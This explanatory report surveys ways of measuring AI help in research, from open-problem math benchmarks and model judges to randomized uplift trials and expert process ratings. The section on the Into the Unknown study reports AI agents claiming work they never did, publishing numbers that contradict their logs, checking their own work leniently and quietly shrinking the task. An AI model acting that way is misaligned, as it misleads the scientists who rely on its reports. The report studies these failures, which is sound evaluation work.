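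The first scores are already an outdated guide to what AI can do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by October 29, 2026, including the five that GPT-6 Astra had settled in Epoch AI's runs. Some of these solutions may now be public, so future AI models may learn them in training. Epoch AI plans to compare such models only on conjectures that were still open when their training data ended. That set will shrink as people and AI solve more conjectures, making small differences between models even harder to detect.

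### Counting the failures

Many of those solutions came out on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI published results from an unreleased model. Leech and colleagues count 722 papers on 372 open problems. They report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it produced a result on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI describes 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The success rate is about 6% if only full solutions count.

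Without the 4,000, readers could not tell a model that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails but gets many chances. Leech and colleagues note that the rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement was 45%. The model did not necessarily get worse, since the second set of problems could have been much harder. A success rate is informative only alongside a description of the problems and how they were chosen, which is why Bloom picked his 68 before the testing began.

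The number of attempts also affects how much computing each result takes. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If that figure leaves out failures, and each failure took as long as a success, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing for every result. That may still be a small amount for a solution to a serious open problem. But a researcher who uses three hours of computing on one particular problem will most likely get no result.

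OpenAI's disclosures partly answer Tao's other complaints. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to the company, most results came from one prompt to one AI agent, which would leave little room for human guidance during the work. But OpenAI published the prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten results, and one of the best-known results, on the Riemann zeta function, did not come from the standard procedure. The fifth weakness also remains, because outsiders could not run the unreleased model on their own problems or compare it with others under the same conditions.

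### Proving the right statement

OpenAI had supplied complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results by the time Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release. Such a proof shows that the formal statement is true, but not that it matches the question mathematicians had asked. Someone who knows the field has to compare the two, and nobody had yet confirmed that they matched for the release.

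Checking that a formal statement matches the intended question is sometimes easy. The result on the zeta function states that it has no zeros with a real part above 7/8, a large step toward the full Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge's proof reached the next month. The accompanying paper has 199 pages, but the formal statement takes nine lines, which a specialist can read carefully, and it uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard library. Checking is harder when a statement depends on long definitions written for the occasion, because a mistake in any of them can change the question.

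An ambiguous word can also lead to a correct proof of the wrong statement. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent tried 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and settled nine. The nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously solved. Problem 741, one of the other three, refers to the "density" of a set of numbers, which has several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under a second, while a third version remains open. All of the agent's proofs were valid, but mathematicians still had to decide whether to call the problem solved.

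A formal version can also miss the point of a conjecture. Vaught's conjecture in logic concerns how many countable models a theory can have, and rules out certain infinite numbers between the smallest infinity and the size of the real line. *OpenFrontiers* dropped a formal version of it during review, on the grounds that this version follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, the claim that there are no infinities of intermediate size. The usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute that hypothesis, so the formal version tested something different from what had interested logicians.

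Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 statements from an existing Google DeepMind library and had AI write the other 18, which Bloom then reviewed. Reviewing statements is much less work than refereeing proofs, and one review serves for every AI model that tries the problem. The results without Lean proofs need ordinary refereeing. Within days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics. The release's proof about which equations have solutions in fractions also relies on two other new papers in the release that nobody had confirmed, so errors in those papers could carry over into it.

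### Conditions in place of an answer

Much of science produces neither an object to test nor a proof. If a physicist asks where a method for simulating plasma stops working, the answer is a set of experiments and an argument about what they show. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, found a way to grade such work. They asked 10 scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The scientists proposed 15, in fields from quantum computing to materials science, and stated what would count as success.

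An AI model turned these requirements into rubrics, written lists of criteria, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Each rubric consists of narrow questions that a grader can answer by inspecting the paper, the code and the logs. A submission has to meet three conditions:

- **Integrity:** The agent did what it reports, and every number in the paper traces back to a log.
- **Completeness:** The agent has delivered everything needed for grading, including working code.
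- **Sufficiency:** The results meet the scientist's own standard for success.

One of the follow-up questions is how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails. For integrity, a grader might check that the simulated runs in the paper took place. For sufficiency, the grader might check whether those runs cover enough noise levels to find the point of failure. The grader doesn't need to know where that point is for either check. A complete and honestly reported paper could still fail on sufficiency if its experiments were too weak to answer the question.

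Each agent received the conditions at the start, along with the original paper, its code and its data. It had internet access and no time limit, and when it stopped, the evaluators could restart it several times to review and improve its own work. Nine agents wrote 135 papers, spending an average of about 14 hours on each. None of the papers met all three conditions, and 114 failed on integrity.

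The most common integrity failures were claims of work the agent had never done, mismatches between the paper and its code or protocol, and numbers that contradicted the logs. All 21 papers that passed on integrity came from three agents: 11 from GPT-6-Astra, 6 from GPT-5.6-Sol and 4 from Claude-Opus-5.5. Lee and colleagues also saw agents check their own work too leniently, persist with failing approaches and quietly reduce the scope of the task.

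These failures matter more in a research partner than the lack of successes. A scientist can work with an agent that reports an experiment as unfinished, but may spend weeks building on an experiment that never took place. Many of these submissions looked like real follow-up papers, so someone reading only the paper would often miss the problem. The grader could find it because the agents also had to submit their code and logs.

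The figure of zero partly reflects a strict rule that a submission must pass every item in its rubrics. Suppose a rubric had 40 items and the grader judged each one correctly 98% of the time. A perfect submission would then pass all 40 only about 45% of the time. Lee and colleagues averaged four gradings of each item, which should reduce such errors, and also calculated results under a rule requiring only 90% of the items. The strict rule makes sense for integrity, because one invented experiment can ruin an otherwise truthful paper.

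The grader, an AI model called GPT-6-Astra, was also the most successful of the agents it graded. If it graded its own work too leniently, its lead in integrity would be too large. But lenient grading cannot explain why it rejected every one of its own submissions on at least one condition. The finding that no agent reached the scientists' standard is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the agents.

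A rubric works only if someone can describe success in advance. That is realistic for planned follow-ups, about half of which were exploratory, with no single number to improve. It is less realistic when the main achievement is noticing that everyone has been asking the wrong question. An agent that abandoned its assigned direction for a better one would probably fail on sufficiency, even if the scientist was delighted with the result.

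### AI models as judges

If nobody has written a program or a rubric to check an answer, someone has to read it and decide whether it is correct. Human referees can do this, as they do for First Proof (2026), but evaluators must ask for their time again for every new system. Model judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of submissions, but they are most likely to fail on arguments that are too new or too long for people to check quickly, which is where evaluators need them most.

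UQ, Nie and colleagues' collection of 500 unanswered questions, uses AI validators only to select answers for people to review. The validators put each answer through several rounds of checks. In the first results, the best model's answers passed on 15% of the questions, and initial human review confirmed some of those answers as correct. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026), which presents the rival benchmark HorizonMath, criticizes UQ for ambiguous questions, fragile validators and dependence on the community to check answers.

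HorizonMath avoids some of these problems by asking for answers that a program can test, but it still needs a model judge. Some of its questions ask for an exact formula for a number that mathematicians can calculate only approximately. The program compares the AI's formula with a very precise numerical value. An AI could match that value by writing out the digits, so the judge looks for such tricks. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that a formula that passes is still a conjecture until somebody proves it.

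*OpenProblemBench* relies much more heavily on model judges. Li and colleagues chose its 82 problems because their solutions should be comparatively easy to assess, for example because a few decisive steps carry the proof. The four judges were told to assess each argument as written, without supplying missing steps, and to mark a problem as solved only if the argument met all of its requirements. The table shows how many problems each judge marked as solved.

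| System | Judge: GPT-5.6-Sol | Judge: Kimi-K3 | Judge: GLM-5.3 | Judge: Qwen3.8-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 15 | 13 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 2 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| Kimi-K3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-5.6-Sol accepted GLM-5.3's solutions to 1.2% of the problems, while Kimi-K3 accepted its solutions to 7.3%. Saying that GLM-5.3 "solves 5.5% of open problems", the average over the four judges, would hide this sixfold disagreement, and the average is no more trustworthy than the judges. It is safest to report such a score as the number of solutions that a named judge accepted.

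The choice of judge changes the ranking as well as the scores, which suggests that the judges differ in more than strictness. GPT-5.6-Sol comes second when it judges itself, but ties for third or fourth under each of the other judges. Only first place is stable. GPT-6-Astra holds it under every judge, but its lead over the next system ranges from eight problems under GPT-5.6-Sol to two under GLM-5.3.

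The order is unstable because the judges' totals differ. GPT-5.6-Sol, itself an OpenAI model, credited the two OpenAI systems with 22 solutions between them, more than the 14 to 19 credited by the other judges. It credited the five remaining systems with 8 in total, fewer than the 22 to 26 credited by the others.

To find out whether this was favoritism or better marking, evaluators could rewrite the submissions in a common style before the judges see them. They could also mix in arguments whose correctness Lean has already settled and see which judge makes the fewest mistakes. Evaluators would learn more from either test than from another AI model's opinion. Experts could also read the submissions on which the judges disagree, which are far fewer than the study's 574.

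Large differences between systems remain when the judge changes. On problems that a system had not solved, judges called its progress substantial in 71% to 93% of cases for GPT-6-Astra, 56% to 90% for Kimi-K3 and 20% to 38% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, depending on the judge. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored below the other two with every judge, but the ranges for those two overlap too much to rank them without comparing their results judge by judge.

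Even with the same judge, a system can get the same score twice while solving mostly different problems. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-Max with and without web access and had GLM-5.3 mark both sets of answers. GLM-5.3 counted five problems as solved each time, but only two problems were solved both times. Web access may have helped with some problems and distracted the system on others, or the differences may be mostly chance. In either case, a researcher who wants to know whether a system can help with a particular problem learns little from the total.

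### Help that never becomes a result

In all these tests the AI works alone and submits finished work, so none of them can measure uplift. They also leave out much of what a researcher would value in the work. For example, proving that a conjecture implies a famous open problem, such as the Collatz conjecture, can explain why nobody has settled the original conjecture. Adamczewski and Bloom say people would often regard such a result as the last word on the conjecture, but *FrontierMath Erdős* gives no credit for it because the conjecture remains open.

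A second proof of the same result also gets no extra credit. GPT-6 Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 seem on a first reading to use three distinct arguments, as do its four proofs of problem 126. Comparator returns the same result for all of them, though a mathematician might consider one argument a dead end and another the start of a method that works on other problems.

The tests also supply the question, which in many fields is harder to find than the answer. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them. An AI that suggested the right lemma to Litt would have done the hard part but would have no theorem of its own to submit. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientists also chose the research direction before the agents began.

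*OpenProblemBench* comes closest to recording help that falls short of a full solution, because its judges grade partial progress. Qwen3.8-Max solved no more problems with web access than without it, but its attempts with substantial partial progress rose from 59 to 68. Those nine extra attempts could help someone already working on the problems a great deal, or not at all if that person already knew the results. The judges compared each attempt with the progress described in the problem statement, which may be much less than a specialist knows.

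Some of the most useful help may come after the checker has accepted the answer. GPT-6 Astra disproved problem 1 with an argument about sequences of matrices, and Lean confirmed that it was correct. Bloom then tried to understand the argument, which made more sense to him when he recast it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points in space. An AI that had helped him do this would not have scored higher on the benchmark, because the problem already counted as settled.

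## Comparing research sessions with and without AI

To measure uplift, evaluators need to know how far a researcher would have got without the AI. They cannot observe this for a session in which the researcher used it, so they compare that session with sessions without the AI. The comparison is unfair if researchers choose when to use the AI, because keen users may be more productive anyway and most people save the AI for work that suits it. In a randomized controlled trial, evaluators randomly assign who uses the AI and when, and the sessions without it serve as the control.

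### Three ways to randomize

In the simplest trial, evaluators give everyone the same problem, randomly assign half the participants to work with the AI, and compare the two groups. Nobody works in both conditions, so nothing a participant learns in one can affect the other. But researchers differ greatly in ability, and in a small trial chance may put most of the strong ones in the same group.

Evaluators can also randomize tasks. Each participant lists the tasks they plan to do, and a coin flip decides for each task whether they may use AI. Evaluators can then compare each person's work with and without AI, while participants carry on with their real work. This works for a programmer with dozens of bugs to fix, but not for a mathematician who spends the whole year on one conjecture.

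In a crossover trial, each person works on one problem with the AI and a different one without it, because nobody can start the same open problem afresh. A mathematician who spent Monday on a conjecture knows on Tuesday which approaches failed, and cannot unlearn an idea that the AI suggested. A long break helps little if they keep thinking about the problem. An AI model working alone can start afresh each time, so Epoch AI could give GPT-6 Astra six separate attempts at one Erdős problem.

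One of the two problems may be easier. People may also do better in their second session because they have warmed up, or worse because they are tired. Evaluators can account for both effects by randomly assigning participants to four groups that cover every combination of problem order and session order (with AI first or without AI first). In the invented example below, experts score progress from 1 to 7. An unaided first session on problem A scores 3. Problem B is easier and adds 1 point, going second adds 0.5, and using the AI adds 1.

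| Group | First session | Second session | Score with AI | Score without AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A with AI | B without AI | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | A without AI | B with AI | 5.5 | 3 | +2.5 |
| 3 | B with AI | A without AI | 5 | 3.5 | +1.5 |
| 4 | B without AI | A with AI | 4.5 | 4 | +0.5 |

No single group gives the right answer, and group 1 even makes the AI look harmful, but the four differences average exactly 1.

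The balancing fails if the AI has a lasting effect. If participants learn something from the AI that adds 0.4 points to a later session without it, the differences in groups 1 and 3 each fall by 0.4 and the average difference drops from 1 to 0.8. Evaluators can check for this by comparing only the first sessions, which gives 1 again, but they lose the advantage of comparing each participant with themselves.

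A trial at the clothing retailer Gap shows how timing and order can distort results. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of teaching 388 people to use the same AI tool. The whole control group came in the morning and the whole treatment group in the afternoon, so any effect of the time of day would look like an effect of the teaching. The treatment group also began with a joint exercise in which 77 people could not connect with their partners. The treatment group's opinion of AI later improved more than the control group's, but Farach and colleagues think it was probably just recovering from the first exercise.

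### Keeping the two conditions comparable

Evaluators cannot look up how hard an open problem is, but they can ask specialists to pair problems by field and expected difficulty, or ask participants to forecast how long each would take. Specialists will sometimes be badly wrong. Randomly assigning problems to sessions with or without AI still ensures that neither group gets harder problems on average, so poor matching makes the comparison less precise but does not bias it.

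Participants also differ in how well they use AI. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, a project led by the research institute RAND, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience running such trials. One complained that people fail to distinguish how well users do with the AI today from how well they would do after a few years of practice. A trial with beginners can measure only the first. Evaluators can train everyone to a common level beforehand, but then the participants no longer resemble ordinary users. It is probably best to measure each person's skill before the trial and report results separately for stronger and weaker users.

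Participants in the control group can easily open a chatbot in their browser. If 30% of them secretly used the AI and benefited as much as the AI group, a true uplift of 10 points would be measured as 7. Even honest participants may be unsure what a ban on AI covers, since search engines often have AI built in.

People in the control group can also get help from AI indirectly, through colleagues. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends monitoring whether people follow the rules and choosing the unit of randomization to fit how participants affect one another. If members of a laboratory share everything they learn, for example, evaluators should assign each laboratory as a whole to one condition. They then learn much less from ten laboratories of ten people than they would from 100 people working independently.

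Evaluators also can't hide from participants whether they have the AI. Someone who considers it essential may put in less effort without it, which would inflate the measured uplift. Paskov and colleagues list these expectation effects among the difficulties their interviewees reported.

### Why solved problems are a poor outcome

The obvious outcome to compare is the share of problems solved, but this takes far more attempts than most evaluators can afford. Imagine that researchers solve 10% of a set of problems without the AI and 20% with it. Evaluators usually want a trial with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. They also usually test at the 5% level, so that if the AI made no difference, the trial would wrongly report one only 5% of the time. The number of attempts needed in each condition is then roughly:

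n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.01 = 196

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The trial needs about 200 attempts in each condition, or 400 altogether. If each attempt takes a week, detecting a doubling of the success rate would take one researcher about eight years.

A solve rate of 10% is also optimistic for open problems. To detect a rise from 1% to 2%, the trial would need about 2,300 attempts per condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance level of 0.5% for novel claims instead of the usual 5%, which would increase the original 200 attempts per condition to about 340.

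Few trials are nearly this large. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and the median study had 110 participants. If each of 110 people made one attempt, half of them with the AI, the trial would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10% to 20%. If a trial of that size finds no significant difference, that is very weak evidence that the AI does not help.

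### What to measure instead

Outcomes that vary by degree need fewer participants. If the AI raises a progress score by half a standard deviation, 64 people per group are enough to detect the effect with 80% power. A crossover trial, in which each person works once with the AI and once without it, can need fewer still. If half of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between people, 34 people in total are enough. If only a tenth does, because the choice of problem matters much more, the trial needs 59. However, it is difficult to find a meaningful measure of progress on a problem that is still unsolved.

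Evaluators could time how long participants take to prove a lemma, an intermediate result on the way to a theorem. Evaluators can measure the time exactly and check the proof with a proof assistant. But someone must already know that the lemma is true and useful, which means part of the open problem has already been solved. The measure also penalizes a participant who finds a way to prove the theorem without the lemma.

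Average completion times can be misleading when some researchers don't finish. If four out of ten finish without AI, taking five hours on average, and eight out of ten finish with AI, taking six, the AI looks slower even though twice as many people finished with it. Evaluators should therefore compare the share of each group that has finished after each hour, counting everyone who started.

Counting the dead ends participants rule out gives credit for useful failures. But an AI can inflate the count by proposing and dismissing a dozen weak approaches. The count also rises when the AI wrongly dismisses an approach that would have worked, so someone has to check every argument for dismissing one. Specialists could list tempting approaches in advance and count only those, but a participant would then get no credit for ruling out one the specialists had not thought of.

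Experts can also rate participants' progress without knowing who used the AI. This is the most flexible measure, because experts can credit a new definition or a better question as well as a lemma. It is also the most subjective, because experts judging work on an open problem are partly guessing what will turn out to matter. Polished AI prose may also sway them or reveal who used the AI. Participants could use a standard form to report what they tried and established, which would hide some differences in style.

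### What developers believed and what METR measured

The best-known trial of AI with skilled professionals comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 tasks they wanted to do, each about two hours long, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task.

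The developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best tools of early 2025. They reported their own working time, and they recorded their screens so the researchers could check that they followed the rules. Becker and colleagues used time as the outcome because AI can increase lines of code without helping developers get more done. They also used the forecasts to adjust for task difficulty.

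The developers' forecasts implied that a task taking 100 minutes without AI would take 76 minutes with it. The economists the researchers asked expected 61 minutes, and the machine learning experts expected 62. The trial's estimate was 119 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 102 to 139. Afterward, the developers still believed that AI had cut the time to 80 minutes.

By then each developer had done about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI, and as a group they still got the direction of the effect wrong. A researcher who says that an AI saved a week on an open problem has even less evidence, because they have never tried that problem without it. The slowdown result is now out of date. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes, many of them specific to the setting, and warned that better models might speed up the same developers.

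METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time taken by an estimated 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the returning developers and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the new ones, so AI may have made no difference for either group.

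METR considers these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept tasks out of the trial. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

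Leaving out just a few tasks can distort the result. Suppose a developer has eight 2-hour tasks, on which AI saves 5% of the time, and two 20-hour tasks, which AI cuts to 2 hours each. AI reduces the total from 56 hours to about 19, or by 66%. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured reduction is 5%.

The work participants withheld may have been the most like research. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant in the first trial recalls withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The participant also left out large, open-ended projects because neatly defined tasks seemed to suit the study better.

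The 66% figure could also overstate the benefit, since the developer might never have spent 40 hours on those two tasks without AI. In that case, they gained two extra pieces of work, which may not have been worth much. METR (2026) therefore asked about value as well as speed in a survey of 349 technical workers, more than half of whom were researchers, academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR worded the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between belief and measurement, gave the lowest estimates of value of any group.

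OpenAI also relied on self-reports in a pilot with scientists. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pilot participants estimate AI nearly halves research time* (2026), the researchers surveyed estimated that the same work would have taken nearly twice as long without AI. This question covers only work people did when they had AI, including tasks they would otherwise have skipped, and METR suspects that such questions produce inflated answers. The estimate could still be roughly right, but we can't tell without a control group.

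METR has since tried a design in which nobody has to give up AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

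Participants could not hold tasks back, because everyone had the same one. But the design measures only one model's advantage over another, not the advantage of either over working without AI. It also relies on the script's running time to measure each person's progress at any moment. Evaluators have no such measure for a conjecture, so they could not tell when one group had caught up with the other.

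### Trials with researchers

Hardly any of the trial evidence is about open problems. The developers in METR's trial mostly fixed bugs and added features, and METR's newer task has a numerical target. The largest trial with researchers tested feedback on papers they had already written.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that trial, which randomized 34,340 papers posted in the first half of 2024 on arXiv, a website that does not require peer review. Authors in the treatment group received an email with a link to AI feedback on their paper, including a review, suggested titles and a grammar check. Authors in the control group received nothing. Wang and colleagues excluded 3,320 papers that had been revised before the feedback went out, since it could not have caused those revisions, leaving 31,020 papers.

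In the following month, the treatment group posted one more revision per 200 papers than the control group, or fewer than 80 extra revisions in total. This was a 12.55% increase, but the control group posted only about four revisions per 100 papers. The average includes authors who never opened the feedback, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger.

The feedback may also have made authors more likely to use AI later. Among authors whose earlier writing showed little sign of AI use, detection software attributed 15.0% of the text in the treatment group's later abstracts to AI, compared with 14.2% in the control group's. Such software makes mistakes, but random assignment should spread them evenly between the groups.

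The feedback had a clearer effect on authors who may have less access to criticism from colleagues. Revisions rose by 19.9% on papers from countries where English is not an official language, and by 18.9% among authors earlier in their careers. Wang and colleagues found no significant effect on papers with an author in an English-speaking country or among more senior researchers. This fits the idea that AI helps most where feedback is scarce, but finding a significant effect in only one of two groups is weak evidence that the groups differ.

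Nobody in this trial judged whether the revisions improved the papers. The control group received no email, so some authors may have revised simply because a message reminded them of their paper. Wang and colleagues point to signs that authors made more changes of substance and not just of wording, which suggests that some did engage with the feedback. The trial shows that AI feedback can change what authors do with a finished draft, but it doesn't show that the feedback helps them solve a problem.

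*We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, November 2026) studied research more directly, but had no control group. Three teams of four AI researchers had 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper. Everyone could use several AI tools, and a silent observer in each team recorded what the team did with the AI's output. In 33 recorded interactions, the teams accepted one result unchanged and modified five. The observers recorded no decision about the other 27. All three teams complained that the AI produced material faster than they could evaluate it, and one stopped using AI to design its experiment.

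Teams without AI might also have skipped their checks, since 100 minutes is very little time for an empirical paper. The 27 missing decisions may partly reflect overloaded observers. Nobody scored the quality of the papers, so the sprint cannot show whether the teams did better or worse than they would have without AI. Sankaran and Banerjee acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of AI from that of the deadline, and offer their observations as hypotheses. Testing these would require teams with and without AI, some of each with 100 minutes and others with much longer.

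### When the AI changes during the trial

Unlike a drug, an AI model may change during a trial because its provider updates the model, its safety filters or the software around it. Paskov and colleagues list this among the problems distinctive to AI trials. If the model improves in the third week of a six-week trial, the measured uplift mixes two models' effects and may not be accurate for either. In a crossover trial, the problem is worse if most participants happen to have their AI sessions late, so evaluators should spread sessions with and without AI over the same dates.

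*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends "pinning" the model, which means using one fixed version throughout the trial. Pinning makes the result easier to interpret, but researchers may have stopped using that version by the time a long trial ends. A trial can instead give participants access to the best AI available at the time and log the version used in each session. This is closer to the choice a university faces, but another team cannot repeat the trial because the same mix of models will not be available again.

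A two-year trial of PhD students and junior economists is planned to start in May 2026, with a target of 504 participants. They will either receive an AI tool that gives detailed feedback on their papers or work as usual. The outcomes include how often journals reject their papers without review, how often journals invite a revised version, and how many working papers the participants circulate.

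Participants in the control group may use ordinary chatbots, so the trial measures what the special tool adds beyond those chatbots. That difference could shrink because the chatbots improve. The control group also gets the tool after 12 months, which leaves only one year to compare participants who have it with participants who don't, and journals can take much of a year to decide on a paper. A secondary outcome is a quality score from the tool's own AI editor. Participants who have spent months following the tool's advice should score well whether or not their economics research has improved. According to the trial's plan, the score does not measure scientific validity.

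Shorter trials avoid most of these difficulties. A crossover trial in which 34 researchers work for one day with the AI and one day without it could finish within a week, before the model changes. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments because people may be more willing to go without AI for a short time. In a day, a researcher can prove a small lemma or find out why an approach fails, but can seldom solve an open problem, so the trial's result would depend mainly on how experts rated the work.

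## Expert ratings of how the work was done

An expert can score how well the researcher and the AI worked even when a session ends without a solution. The expert gives this score, called a process rating, without knowing whether the result is right. Nobody knows that yet for an open problem, so evaluators don't have to hide anything from the expert. The expert reviews the session record and scores things like whether the researcher and the AI tested their assumptions.

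### Results, satisfaction and counts

Experts who rate the result may learn little about the work behind it. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (2026) describes a judge that scores the final product of each human-AI session from 1 to 5, so a travel plan gets the same score whether it came from careful work or a lucky guess. For data analysis, the judge also sees parts of the computing history, but only to check the report against the calculations.

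User satisfaction ratings are easy to collect but often uninformative. Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026), in *Kolab*, recorded 50 professionals from 40 occupations as they worked with Anthropic's Claude on problems from their own jobs. Participants rated the collaboration 5 out of 5 in 54.9% of sessions and 4 in another 29.7%. Scores this high do little to separate good sessions from bad ones, and users who don't notice the AI's mistakes have no reason to lower their ratings.

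Evaluators can also count events. Hayati and colleagues labeled what participants did with 692 pieces of AI output. Participants adopted 65.9% unchanged, modified 19.1% and rejected 15.0%. But a researcher who adopts a false lemma also raises the adoption rate. *A rating scheme for assessing the quality of computer-supported collaboration processes* (Meier, Spada and Rummel, 2007) makes a similar point about conversations between people. A pair that talks a lot about how to organize the work may be well organized or may be repeatedly failing to get organized, and it takes a rater, rather than a count, to tell which.

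### Nine dimensions for a pair of people

Meier and colleagues produced the best-developed instrument of this kind, for pairs of one medical student and one psychology student. The two students worked together over a video link to diagnose a fictional patient, and each case required knowledge from both fields.

They first tried to derive the scheme from data alone. They transcribed the conversations of four pairs, two successful and two unsuccessful, and condensed them into six categories, such as "goal conformity" and "handling of conflicts". Two coders then applied the categories to other pairs from the same study and found it hard to agree. The categories were too close to the content of the four original conversations and left out things that mattered in the new ones, such as checking from moment to moment that the partner had understood. A scheme built from a few memorable AI sessions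 on one conjecture could have the same problems.

Meier and colleagues then combined their categories with earlier research on communication, group decisions and teamwork. This gave them nine dimensions and a handbook that describes ideal behavior for each.

| Dimension | What an ideal pair does |
|---|---|
| Sustaining mutual understanding | Explains technical terms, asks for feedback and shows that it has understood |
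| Dialogue management | Takes turns smoothly, without talking over each other |
| Information pooling | Draws out what each partner knows and explains how it bears on the case |
| Reaching consensus | Weighs arguments for and against, even when both partners agree from the start |
| Task division | Splits the work into steps that suit each partner's expertise |
| Time management | Watches the clock and leaves enough time for the remaining steps |
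| Technical coordination | Handles the software well and agrees who writes in the shared document |
| Reciprocal interaction | Treats each other with respect and contributes equally |
| Individual task orientation | Stays focused and makes an effort (scored separately for each partner) |

Raters scored each dimension from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good), with verbal labels only at the two ends. To prepare, the second rater read the handbook, watched clips that illustrated each dimension, and watched a full recording of an especially good pair. This rater then scored two practice recordings and discussed every difference with the trainer. Rating an hour of video took about two hours and required no transcription.

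### What the test on 40 pairs found

Meier and colleagues tested the scheme on 40 new pairs. A second rater scored eight of them to give an intraclass correlation for each dimension. The raters also scored each recording in three blocks. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistent the scores are across blocks. A low value could mean that the rating was erratic or that the pair's behavior changed. Each student also took a test on what good collaboration looks like, and Meier and colleagues correlated the test scores with the ratings.

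| Dimension | Agreement between raters | Consistency across blocks | Correlation with knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustaining mutual understanding | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Dialogue management | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| Information pooling | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Reaching consensus | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Task division | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Time management | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| Technical coordination | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
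| Reciprocal interaction | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| Task orientation, psychology student | 0.19 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Task orientation, medical student | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.48 |

Meier and colleagues treated agreement above 0.7 as good enough for comparing groups, and only task division, time management and technical coordination reached that level. A rater can see whether a pair is keeping track of time, but has to infer whether a student is trying hard or withholding important information. Information pooling probably matters more to research than time management does, but the raters' agreement on it was only half as high.

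Eight pairs are too few to estimate these figures precisely. The 95% confidence interval for an agreement of 0.67 runs from about 0 to 0.92. Even the intervals for the highest and lowest figures in the column, 0.86 and 0.19, overlap.

The consistency figures look better, but the same rater scored all three blocks, so a strong first impression could have raised those figures and made the dimensions look more alike than they were. All the correlations between dimensions were positive, reaching 0.82 between task division and time management. This may be because good pairs do most things well, or because raters form a general opinion of a pair and apply it to every dimension.

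The evidence on the ratings' validity is mixed. Before the session, some pairs had watched an example of good collaboration and had it explained to them, while control pairs had practiced without instruction. On a scale shifted to run from 0 to 4, the instructed pairs averaged 3.13 on task division and 3.04 on time management, compared with 1.29 and 0.83 for the control pairs. The ratings seem to reflect the effects of training, although raters could sometimes guess from the conversation which training a pair had received.

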